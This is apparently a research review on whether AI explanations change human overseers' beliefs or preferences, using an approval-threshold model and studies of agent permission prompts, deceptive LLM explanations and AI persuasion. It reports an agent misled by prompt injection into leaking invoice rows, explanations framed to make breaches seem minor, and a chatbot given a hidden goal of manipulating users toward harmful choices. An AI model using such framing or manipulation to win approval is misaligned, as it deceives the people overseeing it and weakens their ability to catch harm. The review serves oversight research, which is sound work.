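# Whether AI explanations change human overseers' beliefs or preferences, and how to audit that influence

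## Two ways an explanation can change an overseer's decision

In human oversight of artificial intelligence, people approve, rate, correct or reject what an AI system does or says. The person who does this is an *overseer*, and the observable result, such as a yes, a no or a score, is the overseer's *verdict*. Overseers often receive an *explanation* along with the output, meaning anything given to them as a reason for it, such as a written rationale, a set of weights on the input features, cited evidence, a critique or a summary of the model's internal workings. An explanation can change a verdict by changing what the overseer believes about the case or how much the overseer minds the possible outcomes. Either change can lead to the same verdict.

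### Approving an agent's request

Much of this work now concerns AI agents, language models that search inboxes, edit files and send messages for a person, and that pause for permission before a consequential step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note containing planted hostile instructions and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

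The user has allowed the tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request reveals the breach. To catch it, the overseer has to connect the attachment to the raw rows, and those rows to the restriction the user stated at the start.

How often people manage this depends a good deal on what they see on the screen. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers approve or deny requests of this sort, half of which broke the user's restrictions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt, with 20 people assigned to each kind.

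| Prompt | What the reviewer sees | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Action-grounded | The exact file, tool and recipient as well | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Chronological log | The user's original restriction and every earlier step, in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| Consequence ledger | The same facts as the log, with a statement of what the action would bring about | 24.2% | 85.8% |

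The study was exploratory and not preregistered. Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from adding facts. The ledger contains the same facts as the log, and its adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

Overseers of AI systems that only predict or classify see other kinds of explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) lists the usual types: scores for how much each feature mattered, rules, similar or contrasting past examples, a simpler model that stands in for the original, and structured summaries of the computations inside the network. A physician with a chest radiograph and a model's risk score might also see a heat map of the image, or the case of the most similar earlier patient for whom the model made the opposite prediction.

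### The approval rule

Guo and colleagues break any such task into the actions open to the person, the possible states of the world, a probability for each state, and a utility for each pairing of action and state. A *belief* is the probability a person gives to a state, such as "this file contains rows that the user said must not leave". A *preference* is how good or bad the person considers each outcome, which can be expressed as a number, its utility.

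Let *p* be the overseer's probability that the action is harmful. If the action is safe, approving it brings a benefit *b*. If it is harmful, approving it brings a loss *L*. Count rejection as zero in both cases. Approval is then worth (1 − *p*) × *b* − *p* × *L* on average, and the overseer does better to approve whenever that figure is above zero. Rearranged, the condition for approval is:

[*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (*L* / *b*) < 1

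The left-hand factor is the odds of harm, which reflects the overseer's beliefs, and the right-hand factor is the loss relative to the benefit, which reflects their preferences. Solving for *p* gives *b* / (*b* + *L*). This *approval threshold* is the highest probability of harm at which the overseer still approves, and it depends only on their preferences.

Medicine has used the same arithmetic for decades to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's classic formula for the treatment threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. If rejection replaces treatment and harm replaces disease, B becomes the loss avoided (*L*), H becomes the benefit forgone (*b*), and the formula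 becomes *b* / (*b* + *L*). The original model did not explicitly include the values of the person deciding, and Djulbegovic and colleagues add a factor for them. With this factor, a patient who weighs the harms of treatment twice as heavily needs twice the probability of disease before treatment is worthwhile.

In the invoice case, suppose the overseer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that report.csv breaches the restriction, and considers a breach nine times as bad as a completed errand is good. Then *p* = 0.20, *b* = 1 and *L* = 9. The odds of a breach are 0.25, and multiplying them by *L*/*b* gives 2.25, so the overseer rejects.

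Suppose the agent attaches explanation A, a note that describes how it made the file and mentions only monthly totals. The overseer finds the note credible and lowers *p* to 1/13. Suppose instead that the agent attaches explanation B, which contains nothing new about the file but describes this kind of breach as a technicality between professionals. The overseer still puts the chance of a breach at 20%, but now minds a breach only a third as much as before.

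| | *p* | *L* | Product | Approval threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.20 | 9 | 2.25 | 0.10 | Reject |
| After explanation A | 0.077 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.10 | Approve |
| After explanation B | 0.20 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Approve |

Explanation A moved the probability below the threshold. Explanation B moved the threshold above the probability. Someone who sees only the verdict cannot tell which of these happened. (Since only the ratio of *L* to *b* matters, B could equally have worked on the other side, by making the overseer care three times as much about getting the errand done.)

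Real overseers make different decisions when given the same facts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people supervise a simulated day of errands in which an agent sometimes went beyond what they had asked for. Of the 34 who ruled on every action one at a time, 12 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet and 22 did not, although all of them read the same plain description. Some of the 12 may have thought it unlikely that anyone would need the timesheet again, while others may have thought it likely enough but not cared. Yan also distinguishes whether the task required an action from whether the person wanted the agent to take that kind of action without asking. An airport ride, for example, was part of the assigned task, but a participant could still prefer that the agent ask before paying for it.

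The rule describes somebody who weighs the case, but many approvals involve no weighing. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a test with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt per session with a plainly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. These figures come from the company's own post announcing that an automated check would replace most such prompts, so it had a reason to want human review to look weak. Still, the decline within a session is hard to attribute to changing values. Tiredness could explain it, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect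 fatigue rather than preference. The testers' beliefs may also have changed, since fifty harmless prompts in a row are some evidence that the next one is harmless too.

### Wanting a thing for itself, or for what it leads to

What an overseer wants can change without any change in what the overseer values. A *fundamental preference* is wanting something for its own sake, and an *instrumental preference* is wanting it because of what one believes it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* recounts that the philosopher von Wright made much the same distinction, using the terms intrinsic and extrinsic. Learning a fact can reverse an instrumental preference without changing the fundamental preference behind it.

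This complicates *L*, because a loss that looks like a plain statement of values may depend partly on a belief. Suppose the overseer doesn't mind an auditor reading the invoice rows, and worries only that the suppliers' prices will reach competitors. The overseer considers such a leak 18 times as bad as a completed errand is good, and thinks there is an even chance of one if the rows are sent. Half of 18 is 9, the *L* in the example. The overseer then learns from an explanation that the auditor's contract forbids any onward sharing, and lowers the estimated chance of a leak to one in six. *L* falls to 3, *p* stays at 0.20, and the overseer approves. The numbers change exactly as they did with explanation B, but this overseer minds a leak as much as before and only thinks one is less likely.

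The solution is to describe outcomes in enough detail that the person doesn't have to guess about anything they care about. For someone who cares about competitors, "The rows reach the auditor" should be expanded to "The rows reach the auditor and go no further." Explanation B counts as a change in fundamental preference because the overseer would mind the breach less than before even with all its consequences spelled out and agreed.

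An explanation made up entirely of facts can change an overseer's values as well as their beliefs. An overseer who reads how a small supplier went out of business after a price leak learns something about the risks. The same overseer may also come to care more about suppliers' confidentiality, even in cases where no firm is in danger. The fact then caused the change in values without giving an ordinary means-to-an-end reason for it.

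### Trust and attention

An explanation can also change how much the overseer trusts the AI. This kind of influence is easy to misclassify because trust feels like an attitude. Under the approval rule, trust counts as a belief about how closely the AI's statements match the truth.

Suppose explanation A had only been the agent's assurance that the file was clean. An overseer who thinks the agent gives that assurance for 90% of both clean and bad files learns nothing from it and keeps rejecting. An overseer who thinks the agent gives it for 90% of clean files but only 30% of bad ones should cut the odds of harm to a third, from 1/4 to 1/12. That is a probability of 1/13, so the overseer approves. An explanation that only moved an overseer from the sceptical view of the agent to the trusting one would therefore have the full effect of explanation A, without adding any facts about report.csv.

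Beliefs of this kind can be badly wrong. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of mostly field evidence on advertising, campaigning and financial advice, describes a laboratory study by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore. People guessed the number of coins in a jar that they could see only from a distance, relying on advisers who had inspected it up close. Their guesses were 28% higher when the advisers earned more for higher guesses than when the advisers earned more for accurate ones, even though everybody knew how the advisers' pay worked.

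The other way an explanation can change an overseer's decision is by affecting which considerations come to mind, and it is unclear whether this counts as changing beliefs or preferences. DellaVigna and Gentzkow divide theories of persuasion into belief-based and preference-based ones, but acknowledge that framing, salience and attention make the distinction less clear. In one of their examples, a South African lender mailed letters advertising loans. Letters that showed one example loan drew more borrowers than letters that showed several, and so did letters with a photograph of an attractive woman. Each effect was about as large as that of cutting the monthly interest rate by two percentage points. The photograph gave no information about the loan, and one example gave less information than several would.

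The consequence ledger in the invoice study is the same type of case, since every fact on it also appears in the chronological log. If the ledger does help, it could do so by letting reviewers notice that the attachment came from the raw rows, which would change *p*. It could also remind a reviewer of the user's restriction, so that someone who had been acting as if *L* were small now acts as if it were large. Whether that is a change in preference depends on whether "preference" means the weight that drives the choice at that moment or the weight the person would give with every relevant consideration in mind.

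### Why it matters which one changed

Anyone who doubts explanation A can open report.csv. In the scenario that Hossain and colleagues describe, the file contains the raw rows, so an inspection would show that an overseer who had lowered their estimate of the probability of harm to 1/13 had moved away from the truth. Refuting the probability itself takes a long run of cases rather than one bad file. Among all the requests to which overseers give that figure, about one in thirteen should turn out harmful. Guo and colleagues rely on this kind of check. Their method needs a true state to score people's beliefs against, but they accept that the utility function may be unknown in practice.

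Inspecting the file can't show whether a breach is nine times as bad as the errand is good, or three times. Clinical researchers take the same view of patients' preferences. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes in passing that patients and clinicians can have different thresholds, and doesn't suggest that any of them are mistaken. Supplying that weight was a large part of the overseer's job in the invoice case. An agent could in principle work out what is in the file, but it pauses for permission partly because somebody has to decide how much a breach matters. Under explanation B, the agent has influenced that decision. Sometimes an organisation fixes *L* in a written policy, and a reviewer's threshold can then be compared with it, but the policy also reflects somebody's preference.

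DellaVigna and Gentzkow argue that persuasion cannot leave receivers worse off if they are rational and messages affect only their beliefs. When persuasion works through emotion or changes preferences, its effect on their welfare is harder to evaluate. In the running example, approval after explanation A is worth about +0.23 to the overseer, whose values have not changed, provided the new belief is accurate. After explanation B, approval is worth +0.2 on the overseer's new values and −1.0 on the old ones. People who disagree about whether B is manipulative disagree partly about which figure should count.

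## How explanations change what overseers believe

### How far an explanation should move a belief

Bayes' rule sets a standard for how much an explanation ought to change someone's mind. In odds form it reads:

odds of harm afterwards = odds of harm before × (share of harmful outputs that come with such an explanation / share of safe outputs that do)

The fraction in brackets is a *likelihood ratio*. In the invoice case, it was 1/3 for the overseer who trusted the agent's assurance and 1 for the sceptic who learned nothing from it. A detailed rationale with a ratio of 1 should also leave *p* at 0.20, however good it sounds. The overseer can approve only if the odds fall from 1/4 to below 1/9, which is the 0.10 threshold expressed as odds. A rationale that accompanies 90% of safe outputs can therefore justify approval only if it accompanies fewer than 40% of harmful ones.

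The ratio can also exceed 1. If an agent attaches a long justification to 90% of its harmful actions and 60% of its safe ones, the justification should raise *p* to about 0.27.

An explanation usually comes with a recommendation, which is itself evidence. The overseer should first adjust for the recommendation, then ask how much more likely this explanation would be if the recommendation were right than if it were wrong. When a language model can argue fluently for either answer, the existence of a fluent argument is almost no evidence (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). The overseer can still learn from the explanation's content. If it cites a particular line of report.csv, the overseer can read that line, and a false claim would probably fail this check, so a claim that passes is much better evidence than one that is only well written.

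### Why the AI disagrees

An explanation can also show an overseer why the AI reached a different answer, which can make the AI's recommendation less convincing. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) formally models this with a rational decision-maker, using medical diagnosis as the main application.

Their model has two features, which could be two signs on a scan. One sign is present exactly when the patient has the disease, and the other is noise. The doctor may miss a sign that is present, but never sees one that is absent, and may misjudge which sign indicates the disease. The AI also observes the signs and judges which one indicates the disease, with its own error rates. The doctor makes an initial diagnosis, receives the AI's recommendation, updates by Bayes' rule, and diagnoses the disease if its probability is at least one half.

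Li and colleagues distinguish two reasons an AI and a doctor might disagree. In an *attention difference*, the AI detects a sign that the doctor misses. In a *comprehension difference*, both detect the same signs but disagree about which one matters. The AI always persuades the doctor when it can point to a missed sign. In a comprehension difference, it persuades the doctor only if the doctor's comprehension is sufficiently worse than its own.

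Suppose that each sign is present in 40% of patients, and that the doctor and the AI each spot 80% of the signs that are present. The doctor picks out the telling sign 80% of the time, and the AI does so 70% of the time. The doctor sees only the left-hand sign but thinks the right-hand sign is the telling one, and so doubts that the patient is ill. The AI recommends diagnosing the disease.

| What the doctor knows | Probability of disease | Diagnosis |
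|---|---|---|
| Own observations only | 29% | No disease |
| The AI's recommendation, unexplained | 53% | Disease |
| The AI also saw the right-hand sign | 100% | Disease |
| The AI saw only the left-hand sign, and considers it the telling one | 38% | No disease |

Without an explanation, the doctor puts the chance that the AI saw the right-hand sign at 24%. That possibility pulls the average up to 53%, which is enough to change the diagnosis. Li and colleagues call this the averaging effect, and their main result is that it can make an AI more persuasive when its reasoning stays hidden. The effect is stronger for people who know they often overlook things, because they more readily suppose that the AI noticed something they missed.

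A rational doctor who cares only about the right diagnosis and can't gather more evidence can't expect to do worse by seeing the AI's reasons, so hiding them doesn't generally improve accuracy. Li and colleagues find that hiding them can help when other incentives are present. Experts may reject correct advice to look competent, and making the AI more persuasive counteracts that. A doctor who can't inspect the AI's reasons may also have more incentive to order another test.

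Under Bayes' rule, the average of a person's possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each one is, equals their current belief. In the example, the doctor is at 53% before reading the explanation, and the weighted average of the two possible later beliefs is also 53%. Someone who expects an explanation to make them more convinced should already be more convinced. If explanations regularly move people towards the AI's answer, whatever that answer is, then those people either misjudge how the AI produces its explanations or aren't reasoning by Bayes' rule.

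### Beliefs about the case at hand

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found this kind of influence in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. In their experiment, 589 people each rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), received feedback from an AI on each one, and could then revise their rating. One randomly chosen group received only a label, "this is true" or "this is false", while the other received the label with an explanation. Everyone received some correct and some incorrect labels, and the researchers called an explanation deceptive when it argued for an incorrect label.

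The explanations came from GPT-3, an early large language model. The researchers prompted it to complete both "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" for each headline, then selected from the results. Their regression implies these average ratings:

| Headline | AI's label | Label only | Label with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Correct | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True | Incorrect | 2.61 | 2.36 |
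| False | Correct | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False | Incorrect | 2.39 | 2.64 |

In every row, the explanation moved the average rating further in the direction of the label, by about a quarter of a point when the label was wrong and by less when it was right. The label itself had a much larger effect. True headlines averaged a full point lower with an incorrect label than with a correct one. Still, adding explanations to incorrect labels reversed the order of the ratings, so that people rated false headlines slightly higher than true ones.

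Since GPT-3 would generate an argument for either label on request, the presence of an argument was not evidence of whether a headline was true. The participants learned only afterwards that some of the feedback was deceptive, so they may have updated their beliefs reasonably, given a wrong assumption about the AI. They also responded somewhat to the content of the explanations. People rated false headlines 0.35 points lower when the explanation did not logically support its conclusion than when it did, but this difference did not appear for true headlines.

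The paper's title makes the stronger claim that deceptive explanations change beliefs more often than honest ones. Ratings did move roughly a third of a point more after deceptive explanations. But people whose first impressions are better than chance will disagree with an incorrect label more often than with a correct one, which leaves their ratings further to move. Comparing a label with an explanation to the same label without one avoids this problem. That result is limited too, because Danry and colleagues found no significant added effect of deceptive explanations in a parallel test with 610 people and trivia statements.

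A person's belief can shift without changing their verdict. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) measured the two separately. In the fact-checking half of the experiment, 304 people used a slider to give the probability that a claim was true, from 0 to 100%, before and after reading an AI response. They couldn't choose 50%, so everyone had to take a side. A *belief switch* means that the person crossed the midpoint. The *belief shift* is the number of points the person moved towards the AI's side, and is negative if they moved away.

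Suppose the AI indicates that a claim is true. One person's confidence in the claim rises from 25% to 40%, and another's rises from 40% to 55%. Both beliefs shift by 15 points, but only the second person's answer switches from false to true. A study that recorded only true-or-false answers would miss the first person's change.

Over both halves of the experiment, people switched to the AI's side in 21.0% of trials. In another 37.7%, they moved towards the AI's position without changing sides, either because they became surer of a view they shared with it (28.7%) or because they became less sure of a view it opposed (9.0%). They did not move in 22.1% of trials and moved away from the AI in 19.3%. Some of the movement away happened because people misidentified which side the AI had taken, which they did in nearly 10% of trials.

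Wu and colleagues varied how much supporting detail the response contained and how confident it sounded. The brief version had one citation and one key fact, while the detailed version had at least two of each, plus statistics. The extra detail increased the average shift by 3.7 points and more than doubled the odds of a switch. Compared with hedged wording such as "I'm not sure", neutral wording increased the shift by 5.8 points and about doubled the odds of a switch. Emphatic wording such as "undoubtedly" increased the shift by 3.4 points over hedged wording but had no significant effect on switching.

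Here too, part of the influence came from the AI's tone, which carried no evidence about its accuracy because the AI was always right on factual claims. Participants couldn't have known this, and outside the laboratory a hedge may well be informative. Because the AI gave no wrong factual answers, the experiment can't show whether people would have discounted detailed support for one. It also didn't include an answer without an explanation, so it compares more explanation with less.

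In the other half of the experiment, people rated how much they agreed with opinions from an online debating forum. The average shift was 10.9 points, compared with 15.4 for factual claims. These ratings are harder to interpret as beliefs, since a person may agree more with an opinion because they learned a fact or because they now weigh the considerations differently.

### Beliefs about how the world works

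Overseers who read many explanations may also draw general lessons from them and apply these to later cases. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2021) tested this with an investment game and an older kind of system, which predicted behaviour from a table of personal characteristics.

Each of the 607 participants had 10 units of money and decided whether to invest them with a borrower. A participant who invested received 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had made their repayment choices in an earlier study. Participants could see ten facts about each borrower, including gender, patience, competitiveness and agreeableness.

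The experiment had five stages:

1. Participants made ten investment decisions without help.
2. They chose the three characteristics they most wanted to see before making one more decision.
3. They made twenty decisions with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay. For 301 people the prediction came with an explanation, and for the other 306 it did not.
4. They repeated the second stage with a new borrower.
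5. They made decisions about the ten borrowers from the first stage again, without the AI.

Participants received no feedback on whether their investments had paid off, so any lasting difference between the groups had to come from the explanations.

The explanations used LIME, a method that creates slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula shows how much each characteristic raised or lowered the prediction for the original case. Participants saw these effects as green and red bars.

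The table compares the average size of those pushes with how strongly each characteristic influenced people's decisions. The third column gives the effect of adding explanations while the AI was present, and the fourth gives the change from the first stage to the last among people who had seen explanations. Both columns are in percentage points per standard deviation of the characteristic.

| Characteristic | Average push in the AI's explanations | Effect while explanations were visible | Change after the AI was gone |
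|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | 0.13 | +7.9 | +5.2 |
| Patience | 0.07 | +3.9 | +2.1 |
| Gender | 0.07 | +4.9 | +2.7 |
| Agreeableness | 0.03 | −4.7 | No significant change |

The explanations had a lasting effect on how participants weighed the three characteristics that the model relied on most. Participants initially treated agreeableness as one of the most important characteristics too, but the explanations suggested that it mattered little. Participants gave it less weight while the explanations were on the screen, then went back to their earlier habit.

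Bauer and colleagues interpret this asymmetry as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits what one already thinks. But a strong prior belief would also resist change under Bayes' rule, and their data can't easily separate the two explanations. When they compared people who had ranked agreeableness first to everyone else, the difference was in the direction they expected but was not statistically significant.

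They also inferred these beliefs from choices. The monetary payoffs stayed the same, so the natural interpretation is that people changed their minds about who would repay. But investing also gave the borrower money, so a participant who came to dislike competitive people could have made the same choices. The gender result matters most for oversight. The model counted being male against a borrower, and people who had seen this gave gender more weight in later decisions made without AI. An organisation that audited only the AI-assisted decisions would miss that effect.

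An explanation can be accurate about the model and still leave people with a false belief about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, studied *counterfactual explanations*, which describe how a different input would have changed the AI's output. These are common in loan decisions, where they show applicants what would have led to approval.

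In their scenario, a friend named Tom wants a higher salary, and an AI predicts that he earns less than £30,000. According to one explanation, the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had rented a penthouse. That can be true of a model that has learned a correlation between penthouses and high salaries, but it doesn't mean that renting a penthouse would get Tom a raise.

The first experiment assigned 93 people to three groups. One group considered nine factors with no mention of AI, the second also saw the AI's prediction, and the third saw the prediction with a counterfactual explanation for each factor. Everyone answered two main questions about each factor on scales from 0 to 100: whether they would expect people with that characteristic to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it to try to raise his salary, assuming he had the resources.

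People who saw explanations were more willing to recommend the change than people who saw only the prediction. The exceptions were an advanced degree and the choice between the public and private sector, which people already considered good ways to earn more. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they expected the factors to predict salary. So the explanations seem to have changed beliefs about what causes a high salary, but not about what correlates with one.

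The effect was fairly small, and Tešić and Hahn found it again when they repeated the test with 271 people. As a remedy, they had some participants read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations described those correlations rather than the causes of higher salaries. With the note, people who saw explanations were no more willing to recommend the changes than people who saw only predictions.

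Willingness to recommend something is an indirect measure of causal belief, and some participants may have taken the explanation as a hint about the expected answer. Still, the note worked, which suggests a practical check. If a reminder about correlation removes an explanation's effect on an overseer, the overseer was probably inferring causes from the explanation.

### Beliefs about the AI's reliability

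A small change in how reliable the overseer thinks the AI is can change the verdict. Suppose an AI calls the invoice file safe, and the overseer thinks it judges both safe and harmful files correctly 70% of the time. The odds of harm should fall from 1/4 to about 0.107, which makes *p* about 0.097, just below the rejection threshold of 0.10. If the overseer thinks the AI is right only 65% of the time, *p* falls only to about 0.119, and the overseer rejects.

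Bauer and colleagues measured this belief by asking participants, after each block of ten AI-assisted decisions, to guess what share of the predictions had been correct. Participants earned a small bonus if their guess was within 20 percentage points. The average guess was 71.8% in the group without explanations and 70.6% in the group with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model's true accuracy was 69.8%.

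This is weak evidence that explanations do not change such beliefs. The researchers had already told both groups how well the model performed in testing, so there was little left to infer from the bars. They also collected no guesses before showing explanations, so they could only compare the groups. The bonus paid the same for a wide range of answers, unlike a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they actually believe. In older research on decision-support systems, reviewed by Bauer and colleagues, explanations sometimes raised trust and may sometimes have lowered it.

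The two groups considered the AI equally accurate, but people who saw explanations overrode it in 27.8% of decisions, compared with 22.6% for people who didn't. The model by Li and colleagues may explain why. A participant who valued agreeableness could see from the bars that the AI had the same information but gave it little weight. Without the bars, they could suppose that the AI had noticed something they had missed.

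Trust also affected how much people learned. In the investment game, lasting changes in line with the explanations appeared mainly among participants who guessed that the AI was right at least 75% of the time. In the headline study, incorrect labels more easily misled people who trusted AI more, but trust did not significantly change the added effect of an explanation. The results may differ because readers can find the claims in a written argument plausible without trusting the AI, whereas a coloured bar is only as credible as the model behind it. Danry and colleagues also asked the trust questions in the headline study after the task, so the explanations could already have changed the answers.

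## How explanations change what overseers want and the standards they apply

In the invoice case, explanation B left the overseer's estimate of the risk at 20% but made a breach seem less serious. This kind of influence is hard to demonstrate because researchers usually record people's choices and ratings, which also change when people learn something.

To show that an explanation changed a fundamental preference, researchers have to rule out a change in belief. One way is to tell people the relevant probabilities, so that only their values can change.

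None of the seven main studies discussed here passes this test, although an experiment on moral advice comes close. Little of the evidence concerns overseers. Participants mostly made choices of their own, such as how much to give to charity. In two studies they judged a language model's output or a simulated vehicle's behaviour, but did not receive the system's reasons. Only one study varied the explanations attached to an AI's predictions, and those explanations had an effect without changing what people wanted.

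### Arguing that an outcome matters more or less

An explanation can argue directly about how much something matters, as explanation B did by describing a breach as a technicality between professionals.

Moral dilemmas are useful for testing such arguments because the description fixes what will happen. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) used a dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, which will kill the stranger. Each of 1,269 people read advice and then judged whether pushing the stranger was right. The researchers varied whether the advice was for or against pushing, whether it included an argument, and whether they attributed it to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". ChatGPT had written all of the advice in December 2022. The researchers created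 the versions without an argument by deleting the sentences that supported the recommendation.

The table gives the share of people in each group who judged that pushing the stranger was right.

| Named source | Argument included | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

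The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points. The argument made no significant difference in any of the four comparisons, but with about 300 people in each, an effect of several points could have gone unnoticed. Everyone received advice, so the table doesn't show how far either recommendation moved people from their own view.

Since everyone read the same facts, different beliefs about the outcomes probably don't explain the gap. But the advice could have changed people's answers without making them care less about the stranger's life. They may have treated it as testimony, and concluded that pushing is right because someone who ought to know recommends it. Krügel and colleagues propose another explanation. People find dilemmas unpleasant, so they take any advice as a way out and justify it to themselves afterwards.

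Their evidence for the second account is that people who followed ChatGPT's advice found it more plausible than people who followed the same advice from the moral advisor. When the advice included arguments, the average ratings were 4.31 and 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6. People also credited ChatGPT with less moral authority, so Krügel and colleagues infer that those who followed its advice exaggerated the advice's plausibility to compensate. They consider it unlikely that plausibility came first, because random assignment should have made the groups alike. But the ratings come only from people who followed the advice, so the same gap would appear without any self-justification if people took a chatbot's advice only when they found it especially plausible.

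Hiding an AI's moral reasoning from overseers while still showing them its recommendation may therefore not reduce the AI's influence. Asking people whether the advice swayed them is also unreliable. In an earlier experiment, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023, *The moral authority of ChatGPT*) found that users underestimated how much ChatGPT had influenced their judgment.

Large shifts also occur in conversations where the AI can discuss facts as well as values. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical problems with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some people got problems about purchases, and others got emotional problems such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem came with one good option and three harmful ones. People rated all four on a ten-point scale before and after talking with the AI for at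 least ten turns.

The researchers told a neutral version of the AI to help the user, gave a second version a hidden goal of steering the user towards a particular harmful option, and gave a third the same goal and a list of psychological tactics. With the two manipulative versions, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of the financial cases and 42% of the emotional ones. With the neutral version, they did so in 13% of the emotional cases and either 28% or 36% of the financial ones (the paper's results section and abstract give different figures). The list of tactics made no significant difference to how often people switched.

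Sabour and colleagues describe these as shifts in preferences, but the ratings only rank the options. Participants also played an invented user whose message specified a budget and requirements, so the scenario had already fixed much of what mattered. One harmful product was a pre-order item with few or no reviews, modelled on online scams. Someone who rated it more highly after the conversation had probably come to believe that it was genuine or good value. The emotional problems leave more room for a change in values, since a person could start to care more about quick relief than about repairing a friendship. But the ratings would look the same if the person had instead come to believe that venting repairs friendships.

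### Two experiments on giving to charity

Donations of real money are better evidence of what people want than hypothetical ratings, but they also depend on what people believe a donation will do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a text conversation. Of these, 1,528 talked with the language model Claude Opus 4.6, 1,019 talked with one of 18 professional fundraisers, and the rest had an unrelated conversation. Compared with the unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

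*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found no statistically significant differences in how much people chose to give to charity after AI advice, human advice or no advice. The researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how they would divide the prize with the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers would carry out the winner's decision. Participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or received no advice. On average, they allocated £25.80 to the charity after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice.

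Maier and colleagues had about 140 people in each group, so their estimates are imprecise, but the smaller sample doesn't explain why the results disagree. Their reported statistics are compatible with AI advice lowering donations by about a tenth of the prize, but not with it raising them by a fifth, as happened with the £1 bonus. The experiments differed in several other ways.

| | £1 bonus | £97 lottery |
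|---|---|---|
| AI's instructions | Persuade the person to donate, using facts about what donations achieve | Advise on the decision and stay on topic |
| What people stood to lose by donating | Money they had already earned | Money they would probably never win |
| What people said beforehand | How willing they were to donate | How much they would donate |
| Typical length of the AI conversation | 10 minutes | 4 minutes |
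| Comparison group | Unrelated conversation | No conversation |

The AI's instructions seem to be the most likely cause. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how to divide the prize, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations with participants, it suggested an amount 64% of the time, and those suggestions averaged only £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. According to an automated analysis of the transcripts, human advisers affirmed what the person was doing or planning in 47% of conversations. The AI did so in 87%, which left it little opportunity to change people's plans.

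The AI in the lottery experiment also gave reasons and facts about the charity more often than human advisers did, and participants found its advice considerably more convincing, but it did not change their giving. Confirming that the instructions made the difference would require testing both sets with the same model, charity and stakes, which nobody has done.

Neither experiment shows a change in fundamental preference. The lottery experiment found no detectable change. In the bonus experiment, the researchers told the AI to share concrete facts about the measurable results of individual donations. A person who already cared about children and learned that a small donation achieves more than they had thought would give more without any change in values. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another chance to donate and could not detect an effect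 of either the AI or the fundraisers. This is some evidence against a lasting change in values, although people also forget facts.

The same team's experiments on political opinions suggest that factual beliefs also account for much of the change in those opinions. Across groups of conversations, the average number of checkable claims closely predicted how far people's opinions moved, whether or not the claims were accurate. Human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts.

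### Making one criterion stand out

An explanation can change how much weight an overseer gives a consideration without offering an argument or new information. Suppose the invoice overseer already knows that the auditor is waiting. The agent's note opens with the auditor's deadline and leaves the restriction on raw rows to the last line. If the overseer now gives finishing the errand three times as much weight, they approve with the risk still at 20%, just as after explanation B.

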